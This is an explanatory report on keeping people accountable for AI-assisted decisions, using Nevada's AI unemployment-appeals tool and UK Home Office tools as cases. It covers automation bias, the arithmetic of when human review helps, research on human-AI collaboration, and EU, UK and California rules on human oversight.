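# Keeping people accountable for AI-assisted decisions: advisory-only rules, human review and training in checking AI output

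## What an advisory-only rule asks of people, and how it fails

An advisory-only rule allows an AI system to recommend, rank or draft, but requires a person to make the decision. Organisations apply such rules in hiring, lending, medicine, policing and public benefits, where a wrong decision can seriously harm the person it concerns. The decision-maker of record is the named person who makes the decision and answers for it. The rule protects people from the system's mistakes only if the decision-maker of record notices those mistakes and decides differently. A signature proves that someone approved the outcome, but not that their review could have changed it.

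### One appeal, from hearing to signature

In Nevada, for example, a worker who disagrees with a decision on an unemployment claim by the Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation can appeal. A state employee called an appeals referee then holds a hearing where all sides present evidence and testimony. Without AI, the referee reviews the record, finds the law that applies and writes the decision. In August 2024 state officials approved a contract with Google for a tool that does much of this work first.

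Gizmodo described the plan that year in *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*. The tool takes in the hearing transcript and the documents in evidence, searches a database of Nevada unemployment law and earlier appeals for relevant passages, and writes a recommendation to approve, deny or modify the claim. A referee who agrees signs and issues the document; otherwise, the referee revises it and the department investigates the discrepancy. In *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an award submission, the department wrote that referees keep "full authority and accountability for the final decision". It called the design "human in the loop", a common term for a system whose output takes effect only after a person has acted on it.

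According to The Nevada Independent's March 2026 article *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, the contract for the state's AI appeals tool requires it to reach decisions that state workers judge correct nine times out of ten. If the tool only just met that requirement, one in ten of the drafts referees received would still be wrong. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and did not gather information from all the documents. The department's director, Christopher Sewell, said both faults had been fixed.

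Accounts conflict on when live use began. In Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), the department's chief information officer, Carl Stanfield, described the tool as already in use. According to the award submission, it cut turnaround times by up to 75 per cent. The Nevada Independent found that the department was still testing the tool in March 2026, with launch some weeks away, so it is unclear what work the 75 per cent refers to.

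Suppose the claimant is a hotel cook whose employer says she resigned. She says her manager dismissed her, and a text message among the exhibits supports her. The tool's draft recommends denying her claim, and the referee has to decide whether to sign it.

### Deciding, monitoring and hearing appeals

The referee's job differs from that of a safety driver in a self-driving car, who monitors a system that acts by itself. It also differs from reviewing appeals under full automation, where the system decides and a person looks at the case only if someone complains. These arrangements are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the person does nothing. Under an advisory-only rule, the cook gets no decision until the referee acts. If the referee only monitored the system, the refusal would go out unless he stopped it in time. Under automation with appeal, the refusal would already be in force,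 and the cook would have to know that she could challenge it.

An advisory-only rule guarantees that a person acts, but not that the person thinks about the case. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a process is in effect automated if the operator accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it. Some researchers call this "quasi-automation". The EDPS recommends that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is deciding and design its safeguards accordingly.

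### How much the system settles in advance

An "advisory" AI system can have very different degrees of influence on a decision. It has little influence when a referee decides first and uses it only to draft the letter. The draft may distort his reasons, but he has still decided the outcome himself.

An AI-written summary can influence a decision even under an advisory-only rule, because the decision-maker reads it first. *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), by the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, reports on a pilot of a tool that summarises asylum interview transcripts. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), the minister Alex Norris wrote that the tool is an aid to casework and that decision-makers cannot use it to decide a claim. The tool produces a summary, not a decision, but a caseworker who reads only the summary can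 weigh only what it contains. If it leaves out an arrest that the applicant described, the caseworker has no sentence to check, as they would if the summary described the arrest wrongly.

In another ministerial answer, under Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* heading, the Home Office said specialists had judged 9 per cent of the pilot's summaries inaccurate or incomplete. The specialists removed these summaries before the pilot used them. This protected the applicants, but it also meant the pilot did not test whether caseworkers would have caught the errors themselves.

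Ranking affects a decision even earlier, by determining which cases a person looks at. The Home Office has a second tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which applies rules to immigration records and lists them in order of priority, with a suggested next action for staff to accept or reject. The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's information rights regulator, that IPIC does not recommend whether to grant or refuse an application. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) accepted this account, but the dispute was about releasing documents, and the ICO did not test how staff use the tool. Even on the Home Office's account, a person near the top of the list may face enforcement action sooner than a person near the bottom, and a caseworker who carefully reviews each case as it arrives has not reviewed the order. Tony Bader, a technology executive,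 makes the same point about hiring in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), an opinion piece, where he argues that a recruiter using an AI-generated shortlist approves the final choice after the system has already selected which applicants deserve attention.

A score influences the outcome more directly. In 2017 police in Durham, England, began using a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers kept the final decision but frequently followed the rating, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor. Frequent agreement alone is weak evidence that officers deferred to the tool, since officers with good judgment would often agree with accurate ratings anyway.

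Nevada's tool goes furthest, because it summarises the record, proposes the decision and drafts the reasons. Proposing a decision makes the review easier to study, because the department can count overrides, which are decisions that depart from the AI's recommendation, such as when a referee rejects a proposed denial. But that count won't reveal facts that the summary left out.

### Automation bias and reliance

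Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice, or on the absence of it, instead of checking for oneself. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when the draft cites a section of law that does not apply to the cook and the referee signs it. In an error of omission, a person misses something the system did not flag, as when the draft never mentions the text message and so the referee does not look for it. In their research review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in experts as well as novices and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Their conclusion rests on studies of older decision aids and needs testing against newer ones.

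Four further terms describe what a reviewer does with advice.

| Term | Meaning | In the cook's appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | Accepting AI advice that is wrong | The draft wrongly recommends denial, and the referee signs it |
| Underreliance | Rejecting AI advice that is right | The draft rightly recommends payment, and the referee changes it to a denial |
| Appropriate reliance | Accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, case by case | The referee signs a draft that is right and rewrites one that is wrong |
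| Rubber-stamping | Approving recommendations without examining them | The referee signs whichever draft arrives, without opening the exhibits |

Rubber-stamping concerns how a person works, whereas overreliance and underreliance concern how the decision comes out. If a tool is right nine times in ten, a referee who signs every draft unread will be too, and in those nine cases his record will look the same as a careful colleague's. The override rate, the share of all recommendations that reviewers override, is therefore not very informative by itself, because a low rate may mean that the tool is good or that nobody is checking. Two other measures are more informative: the detection rate, which is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers override, and the false override rate, which is the share of right recommendations that they override. Calculating either requires knowing which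 recommendations were wrong.

Researchers disagree about how strict the test of appropriate reliance should be. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies. Ten used a traditional measure, which counts any correct final decision as appropriate. Another ten used a narrower one, which counts only cases where the person's first judgement differed from the advice. If the referee already thought the cook eligible and the draft agreed, the narrower measure leaves the case out, because it cannot show that he told good advice from bad. This measure needs a judge-first order, in which the reviewer records a judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation. The paper also distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour, so a referee may distrust the tool and still sign its drafts because cases are piling up.

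### Three meanings of accountability

People use "accountability" to mean being named on the record for a decision, having a duty to explain it, or having the power to decide otherwise. An organisation can give someone one of these without the others.

Naming a responsible person is the easiest requirement to meet. The referee's signature shows the cook, and any court, who is responsible for the decision. But a name alone can also do harm, because it gives the organisation someone to blame. The EDPS compares this to aviation, where the label "pilot error" has often hidden poor training, flawed procedures or badly designed controls.

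A duty to explain requires decision-makers to give the reasons that actually led to the outcome. In Nevada the tool writes the reasons, so a referee can sign an argument without having worked through it. Matthew Dahl, a Yale doctoral student who has tested legal AI tools, told Gizmodo that officials or a court might struggle to find where an error in such a decision began. Elizabeth Carmona, a lawyer at Nevada Legal Services, said that a district court cannot substitute its judgement for the referee's on questions of fact. If the draft says that the cook resigned and the referee signs it, a court may have to let that finding stand.

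Staff may be entirely free to reject a recommendation and still find it less work to accept. *Automating the hostile environment*, by the campaign group Privacy International, describes IPIC training materials that the group obtained. It reports that officials must give an explanation when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one. The Home Office replied, in its evidence to the ICO, that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for accepting them. Both accounts can be true. Similarly, Nevada's plan to investigate each discrepancy should help the department find faults in the tool, but it also draws attention to every override and not to decisions where staff sign off on the tool's output.

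### Authority, information, time and competence

A person needs four things to be accountable in all three senses, and the EDPS treats each as the organisation's responsibility more than the individual's.

The first is authority, in practice as well as on paper. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers could override the category, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or forbade this because they feared scrutiny from above. Rewarding speed also weakens authority, because it gives staff a reason not to use it.

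Information means access to the evidence itself and some basis for forming a view independently of the AI system. Nevada's referees are well placed because they conducted the hearing and so, as Stanfield put it, know what they are looking for. A colleague who saw only the summary and the draft could check the citations but could not tell whether the draft had ignored a text message.

Nevada's rule looks most fragile in how little time referees may spend on review. Stanfield told Route Fifty in 2025 that the tool takes two minutes and the referee another three to five to check for errors. A department spokesperson told The Nevada Independent that the review takes 10 to 30 minutes. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services argued to Gizmodo that the promised savings appear only if the review is "very cursory". This goes somewhat too far, since a referee who remembers the hearing well can save hours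 of legal research and typing and still judge the appeal properly. But a hearing can last five hours, and nobody can reread that transcript in five minutes, so at the faster pace the check depends on memory. The simplest appeals took ten minutes without AI, so a ten-minute review saves no time on them, and referees have the most reason to cut it short.

To be competent, the referee must know unemployment law well enough to recognise a wrong citation, and must also know what kinds of mistake the tool makes. AI literacy training is meant to provide the second kind of knowledge by teaching people how AI systems work, how they fail and how to check their output. Nevada's plans create a problem with knowledge of the law. Stanfield called the system "somewhat of a training tool" that can find law a referee has never seen, and the department recommends it for new staff. A new referee who learns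 the law from the tool will have little independent knowledge to check its output against.

### Kinds of evidence

It is unknown whether the referees' review changes outcomes in Nevada. State senator Dina Neal said nobody had reviewed where the system had failed or where automation bias might have occurred, according to Nevada Current's *Nevada lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI* (2026). She wants an audit, and lawmakers plan to take up an oversight bill in 2027.

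Theoretical analysis can show when a reviewer could improve on the AI's advice, but not whether real reviewers do. Written rules set out what organisations must do or have promised to do, and published procedures describe how the work is meant to be organised, but neither is evidence of what happens in practice.

Experiments come closer, because researchers who choose the cases know the right answers and can measure detection rates and compare ways of working. Their weaknesses are the participants and the stakes. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, and about a third simulated the AI system.

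Workplace logs record how real staff handle real cases, but they usually don't include the correct answers. An organisation can address this with seeded errors, which are recommendations it knows are wrong and places among real cases to test whether reviewers catch them. Surveys record what staff believe about their own checking, which may differ from what they do. Inquiries into failures provide the most detailed evidence of how a review broke down, because they can obtain internal documents and testimony. However, they start from cases where harm came to light, so they can't establish how often review fails or works.

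## When a human reviewer improves on the AI's advice: arithmetic and theory

A reviewer who overrides an AI system may correct a mistake or make a new one. Review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if the corrections outnumber the new mistakes. Simple arithmetic shows when they do, and why a reviewer who improves a poor system's decisions can make a good system's decisions worse.

### The break-even condition

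Let e be the AI's error rate, the share of its recommendations that are wrong. Let d be the reviewer's detection rate on those wrong recommendations, and f the false override rate on the right ones. If Nevada's referees signed every draft unread, a share e of their decisions would be wrong. By reviewing, they correct a share e·d of all cases and spoil a share (1 − e)·f. The share of wrong decisions after review is therefore

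e − e·d + (1 − e)·f

which is lower than e only if

e·d > (1 − e)·f

Suppose the tool drafts 1,000 decisions and gets 10 per cent of them wrong, the most its contract allows. The referees override 40 per cent of the wrong drafts and 5 per cent of the right ones. They correct 40 of the 100 errors but also overturn 45 of the 900 right drafts. That leaves 105 wrong decisions, five more than if nobody had read the drafts.

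The referees overturn only one right draft in twenty, but there are nine right drafts for every wrong one. To break even, they would need a false override rate of e·d/(1 − e), or about 4.4 per cent. If the tool's error rate fell to 2 per cent, the break-even rate would be about 0.8 per cent. The table shows the effect of the same referees, with d at 40 per cent and f at 5 per cent, on tools of different quality.

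| AI error rate | Wrong drafts in 1,000 | Errors removed | Errors added | Errors left | Break-even f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 300 | 120 | 35 | 215 | 17.1% |
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 45 | 105 | 4.4% |
| 2% | 20 | 8 | 49 | 61 | 0.8% |

With the worst tool, the referees remove more than a quarter of the errors. With the best one, they triple them.

The condition assumes that there are only two possible decisions, so every override either corrects a mistake or introduces one. But Nevada's referees can also modify a claim, so a referee might replace a wrong denial with a payment from the wrong date, which would correct nothing. The condition also treats all mistakes as equally bad, and it compares review with signing the AI's output unread, not with working without AI. If unaided referees got 150 appeals in 1,000 wrong, 105 would be an improvement on working without AI, even though the review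 contributed nothing to it.

### When one mistake is worse than the other

A wrongful denial could leave the hotel cook unable to pay her rent, while a wrongful payment costs the state some money. To allow for this, let A be the cost of each mistake that the reviewer prevents and B the cost of each mistake that the reviewer causes. Review then helps if

e·d·A > (1 − e)·f·B

Suppose the department considers a wrongful denial three times as bad as a wrongful payment. Among 1,000 drafts that recommend denial, the referees from the first example prevent 40 wrongful denials and cause 45 wrongful payments. If each wrongful payment counts as one unit of harm, they prevent 120 units and cause 45, so their review is worth having. Among 1,000 drafts that recommend payment, they prevent 40 wrongful payments and cause 45 wrongful denials, so they prevent 40 units of harm and cause 135.

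Reviewers with the same skill therefore improve results when they check proposed denials and worsen them when they check proposed payments. A department that accepted these weights could ask for a full review of every proposed denial and a lighter one of proposed payments. The weights matter more as the tool improves. At a 10 per cent error rate, reviewing denials does more good than harm once a wrongful denial is about 1.1 times as bad as a wrongful payment, but at 2 per cent it must be about six times as bad.

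### Why an override rate proves little

The referees in the first example override 85 drafts in 1,000, an override rate of 8.5 per cent. A second group who caught 85 per cent of the wrong drafts and never overturned a right one would also override 85 drafts, but they would leave only 15 errors, while the first group leave 105. A manager who saw only the override rates could not tell the two groups apart.

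If e is the AI's error rate and r is the rate at which reviewers override it, the share of decisions that are wrong after review can be anywhere between the difference of e and r and their sum. With e at 10 per cent and r at 8.5 per cent, that means between 15 and 185 errors in 1,000 cases. The total reaches 185 if every override replaces correct advice with a wrong decision.

Override rates from workplace logs are hard to interpret unless the organisation also has an estimate of the AI's error rate. If the tool is wrong 10 per cent of the time and the referees override 1 per cent of its drafts, at least 90 errors per 1,000 drafts get through. A more useful figure is the share of overrides that are right. When there are two options and both kinds of error are equally serious, review reduces errors exactly when that share is above half. For the first group it is 40 out of 85, or 47 per cent.

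### Why vigilance falls as the system improves

So far d and f have been fixed, but people adapt to the system they review. A referee who detects 40 per cent of errors finds one real error in every 25 drafts if the tool is wrong 10 per cent of the time, but only one in every 125 if it is wrong 2 per cent of the time. Each check takes as long as before, so each error he finds takes five times as much work. If his false override rate stays at 5 per cent, only 8 of his 57 overrides in 1,000 cases will be right, so he will learn to override less from any feedback he receives.

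Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described this problem in factories and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote that designers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, then leave that operator to do whatever they could not automate. This usually includes watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

She gave several reasons why people do this badly. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An alarm can do the watching, but someone must then notice if it breaks, and operators do not monitor equipment well after it has worked acceptably for a long time. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

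Skill also declines without practice, because operators remember best what they use often and learn how a plant behaves by running it and seeing the results. Classroom teaching alone gives them little they can use in an emergency. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on former manual operators, whose skills the next generation would never acquire. Nevada's current referees learned to write decisions without the tool, so human review may be at its best in the tool's first years.

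Bainbridge also argued that if an organisation installs a computer because its judgement is better than the operator's, the operator has no good basis for rejecting that judgement, however much they practise. She called checking the computer's decisions "an impossible task". She also concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

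Her operators mostly monitored machines, so the half-hour limit on watching a quiet display doesn't apply directly to a referee, who has to act on every case. The point about the log does apply, because a person can also sign without paying attention. She also cited a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with computer assistance. The operators still made the decisions, and checking the computer added to their workload.

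More recent research suggests that the form of the assistance matters. In the opinion article *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) summarised his own studies of tools that give direct answers instead of supporting deliberation. People relied on these tools more over time and were less able to detect even obvious errors when the tools later gave wrong guidance. Nevada's tool is of this kind because it delivers a finished draft.

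Losing a skill is not always a problem. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that few people mind that calculators have made them slower at mental arithmetic, because calculators are highly reliable and the skill is narrow. They argue that large language models, the systems behind chatbots and drafting tools, are different because they are not yet reliable across the tasks people give them, and because the skills at risk include the critical reasoning people need to judge their output.

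The arithmetic offers some support for a relaxed view. With a tool that is wrong 2 per cent of the time, referees who sign everything leave 20 errors in 1,000 cases, while the diligent but fallible referees in the table leave 61. But if the legislature rewrote the eligibility rules and the tool went on citing the old ones, the error rate might jump to 30 per cent, and the same diligent referees would then prevent 85 errors in 1,000. Referees who had stopped reading would prevent none, and might be slow to discover that anything had changed. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which revisits Bainbridge's paper, argues on similar grounds that designers tend to treat human variability as a liability, although few of their solutions would work without it.

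### Human oversight as cover for a bad system

Weak review may be worse than useless if it persuades people to accept a system they would otherwise have rejected. Ben Green, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, makes this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which surveys 41 such policies. He argues that people cannot reliably do the oversight these policies require, and that because the policies assume they can, an agency can adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm and answer its critics by pointing to the person who checks it. When the algorithm does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the front-line worker who failed to stop it.

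Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works, under Green's proposal. The public would be able to examine both. Green has since told the Financial Times that overseers face practical obstacles, with tight schedules and many cases to review (reproduced in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

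His claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is easy to overstate, and he notes that some staff have overridden many of an algorithm's errors. How often reviewers catch errors, and how often they wrongly override correct advice, differs between workplaces, so one office's failure does not prove that another's review is worthless. But this variation also supports his proposal. If nobody can assume that review works, an agency should have to measure how well it works before relying on it to justify a system.

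In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls one form of misplaced blame a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on a misleading reading. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe that helped set off the accident. Yet early newspaper coverage blamed human error. The presidential commission described the wider problems but still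 wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been minor.

Elish found the same pattern after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software had failed to recognise the woman, and Uber's system had switched off the manufacturer's automatic braking. The local police chief still suggested early on that Uber was probably not at fault, and the safety driver faced possible criminal charges when Elish wrote.

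In the 1980s a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer rather than its operators. Elish points out that the operators could not see the malfunction, and that months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the accidents became public. A moral crumple zone is more likely when an accident attracts immediate publicity and the person at the controls appears to have been able to prevent it.

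An advisory-only rule creates that appearance. In the first example, 60 of the tool's wrong drafts in every 1,000 go out with a referee's signature. Elish was writing about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and not about legal liability, but a signature identifies someone who could face either. A Financial Times column that The Straits Times published as *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* applied her idea to current office work. One example was Amazon, which has reportedly told junior and mid-level software engineers to get a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. Whether it is fair to blame the senior engineer for a faulty change depends on whether she had the time and information to find the fault.

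### What a person can add

One good reply to these criticisms is that the person may know something the AI does not. The referee heard the cook give evidence, while Nevada's tool has only the transcript and the exhibits. Suppose he is less accurate than the tool on average, but remembers that the employer's witness changed his story when questioned. If he overrides the draft only when he knows something like this, he will catch some errors and rarely overturn a right answer. A reviewer can therefore improve on the AI's advice without being more accurate overall, as long as he can tell when his own information should prevail.

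Another reply is that a decision can be right and still treat someone badly. Due process, the legal requirement of fair treatment by the state, entitles people to have someone consider their circumstances, including those that no general rule anticipated. The cook also needs reasons she can understand and challenge. Both justify involving a person even if the outcome stays the same, but only if that person has actually considered her case.

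It may also matter that the cook can hold a person to account. Her lawyer can question a referee, and the department can discipline him, but nobody can do either to software. This is a strong argument for making someone responsible, but that person need not be the referee. The director who bought the tool and the company that built it can also answer for it, and they have more control over its error rate. It is fair to hold the referee responsible only for mistakes he had a realistic chance of catching.

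### Which cases to automate and which to give to a person

Researchers can measure the value of a person's own information. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), the economists Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky developed a way to work out which cases an organisation should automate and which it should give to a person with the AI's advice.

Their method needs an AI that attaches a calibrated probability, x, to each case, so that, for example, 80 per cent of the statements it rates 80 per cent likely to be true are true. Anyone who follows the AI will be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The economists measure V(x), the probability that a person who sees x classifies the case correctly. The organisation should give the case to a person where V(x) is higher than the AI's own accuracy and automate where it is lower.

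This is the break-even condition applied at each level of confidence. When the AI is 90 per cent sure, its error rate is 10 per cent, and a person improves on its advice only if e·d > (1 − e)·f for cases of that kind. An organisation that knows only the average error rate must review either every case or none, but one with a reliable measure of confidence can send reviewers only the cases where they help.

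In this model, automating a case would never be more accurate than giving it to a perfectly rational reviewer, because she could follow the AI whenever she had nothing better to go on. Automation is worthwhile only because real people misjudge how much weight to give the AI's advice. The method also assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how it is worded or how the organisation selected the cases.

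The economists tested it on fact-checking. In July 2024 they recruited 1,501 people online in the United States, who each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia as true or false. Participants saw a probability from GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, which had no internet access. They could search the web themselves and earned 35 cents for each right answer.

Participants were right 73.5 per cent of the time, almost the same as the AI's 73.3 per cent, but whether they did better than the AI depended on its rating. When the AI put the odds at 50–50, they were right 62 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent they would have reached by following it. When it rated a statement below 33 per cent or above 69 per cent likely to be true, they did worse than if they had followed it.

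In September the economists tested five arrangements on new participants. The table adds the AI's accuracy on its own.

| Who decides | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| People, without AI advice | 68.9% |
| People, who see the AI's exact probability | 72.3% |
| People, who see only one of three levels of probability | 72.5% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI where it is confident, and people elsewhere without its advice | 74.7% |
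| The AI where it is confident, and people elsewhere with its advice | 74.9% |

The second and third rows correspond to an advisory-only rule. The advice made people more accurate than they were alone, but not more accurate than the AI. The best results came from dividing the cases between people and the AI. Showing people the AI's advice on their share added only 0.2 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

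The participants' main problem was overconfidence in their own judgement, rather than automation bias. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29 per cent were true. The economists estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting distrust of the AI would add 0.1. Participants spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it was undecided, but this had only a modest effect on the quality of their own information. Professionals may differ, since an earlier experiment with radiologists found distrust of the AI and no overconfidence.

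Reduced effort could do more damage when a question has more than two possible answers. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, model a rational person who receives AI advice and then chooses how much time and effort to spend on further checking. They prove that the advice can make the person's decisions worse on average if the truth has three or more possible states, but never if it has only two, such as true or false.

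In their example, a patient's condition may be mild, severe or of a type that treatment would harm. Without AI, the doctor thinks tests are worth running before she decides. Advice can shift her beliefs so far that more tests no longer seem worth the effort, even though they would have led to better treatment on average. The cook's appeal could have the same structure if she might have resigned, lost her job through misconduct or lost it through no fault of her own. If a draft made resignation look unlikely, the referee might not ask about misconduct. The proof compares a person with and without AI, so it does not show whether either would do better than the AI alone.

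There is also no general formula for combining two opinions. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves that, without assumptions about how the human and AI forecasts relate to each other, every reliable rule for combining them is "non-collaborative", which in effect means leaving the decision to one party. It suggests that collaboration might still work if one party takes only the "obvious" cases. An organisation that automates the AI's confident cases also needs evidence that the confidence is justified, because high confidence alone does not make a case obvious in this sense. In the fact-checking experiment, the economists had such evidence because they had calibrated the probabilities against known answers.

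Agarwal and colleagues also used their measurements to predict results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model of mid-2026, this time with web search. By itself, the model classified 86.4 per cent of a sample of the statements correctly. They predict that people who made every decision with its advice would reach 83.0 per cent, and that the best division of cases would reach 86.7 per cent. In that division people would handle 13.9 per cent of the statements, down from 45.5 per cent with GPT-4o. No new participants took part, so these predictions assume that people would respond to the newer model's probabilities as they did to the older one's. The economists also checked 20 of the model's apparent errors by hand and found that 12 were faults in the answer key.

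On the same sample of statements, requiring a person to make every decision would not have reduced accuracy with GPT-4o, compared with letting the AI decide alone. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it would reduce accuracy by 3.4 percentage points. Nothing offsets that loss in fact-checking, because no claimant needs to hear reasons or hold someone responsible. In an unemployment appeal, giving the claimant reasons and a person to hold responsible might offset it, if the referee has really considered the case.

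## What laws, regulators and AI companies require

Many laws restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, so their scope depends on how much a person must do for a decision to count as human. Some require only that a trained employee had the power to choose differently. Others apply depending on how heavily the outcome relied on the machine's output, or require someone to find evidence that supports that output. The table compares six sets of rules as of October 2026.

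| Law | Decisions it covers | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation, Article 22 | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Decide without drawing strongly on an automated score |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from December 2027 at the earliest) | High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | Oversee the system, with the skill and authority to override it |
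| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Take a meaningful part in the decision |
| California privacy regulations | Significant decisions by businesses about consumers | Understand the output, analyse it with other relevant information and have authority to change the decision |
| California SB 947 (from July 2027) | Discipline and dismissal at work | Corroborate the output, if the employer relied primarily on it |
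| California SB 1120 | Health insurers' refusals of care as medically unnecessary | Make the decision as a licensed clinician |

None of these laws governs Nevada's unemployment appeals, but a referee who signed the cook's denial after three minutes would pass some of their tests and probably fail others.

### Decisions that draw strongly on a score

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a significant decision based "solely" on automated processing. The right does not apply when a contract makes the decision necessary, a law authorises it with safeguards, or the person has consented to it. The word "solely" appears to exclude every advisory system, because a person always makes the final decision. The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that it is unclear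 how much human involvement Article 22 requires, and that an outsider can almost never prove whether a person really made the decision.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union made this route harder to use. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that the bank almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. Laux and Ruschemeier read the ruling as applying to the whole lending process, so a decision can count as automated even when the bank employee responsible for it had real power to decide otherwise.

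This test is better evidence than a signature of whether review changes anything. But frequent agreement with the scores does not prove that a bank draws strongly on them, since careful officers would also agree with accurate scores. The judgment also sets no percentage of agreement above which a bank counts as drawing strongly on the scores. To show that its officers make the decisions, a bank would need other evidence, such as records of the documents they consulted and the reasons for the refusals they overturned.

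The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of a wider package on digital law. The changes were still under negotiation in the summer of 2026, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm White & Case.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The AI Act adds duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, lending, education and public benefits. It divides these duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence,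 training, authority and support.

The two articles cover three of the four things that a decision-maker of record needs: authority, information and competence. They cover the fourth, time, only if "support" includes it. They also contain more about what overseers must be able to do than about what overseers must do in each case. A deployer could appoint a well-trained referee with full authority, give him more drafts than he can read, and argue that it had met its duty.

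The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a watchlist. Article 14(5) bars deployers from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate.

Suppose the software reports 1,000 matches, 100 of them wrong, and each checker rejects 40 per cent of the wrong matches and 5 per cent of the right ones. One checker would stop 40 wrong matches and discard 45 right ones. If two checkers judged independently and both had to confirm a match, they would stop 64 wrong matches and discard about 88 right ones. The second checker would therefore stop 24 more wrong matches but discard about 43 more right ones. That is worthwhile only if acting on a wrong match is at least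 1.8 times as bad as discarding a right one, which seems plausible if acting means arresting someone. The benefit shrinks if the second checker sees the first one's verdict and follows it.

Articles 14 and 26 do not bind anyone yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply. It postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Its stated reasons include delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), another law firm's briefing, explains that the Commission had wanted the start dates to depend on when such support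 was ready, but the final text sets fixed dates.

The high-risk duties will apply to older systems, such as a hiring tool already in use in November 2027, only if their design later changes significantly. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whatever their age.

The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but it rewrote Article 4, on AI literacy, which covers all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. Since February 2025, Article 4 had required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy. They must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", considering what staff already know and whom the system affects. The European Union added that they need not guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual. Its stated reason was the burden of compliance, particularly on smaller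 companies.

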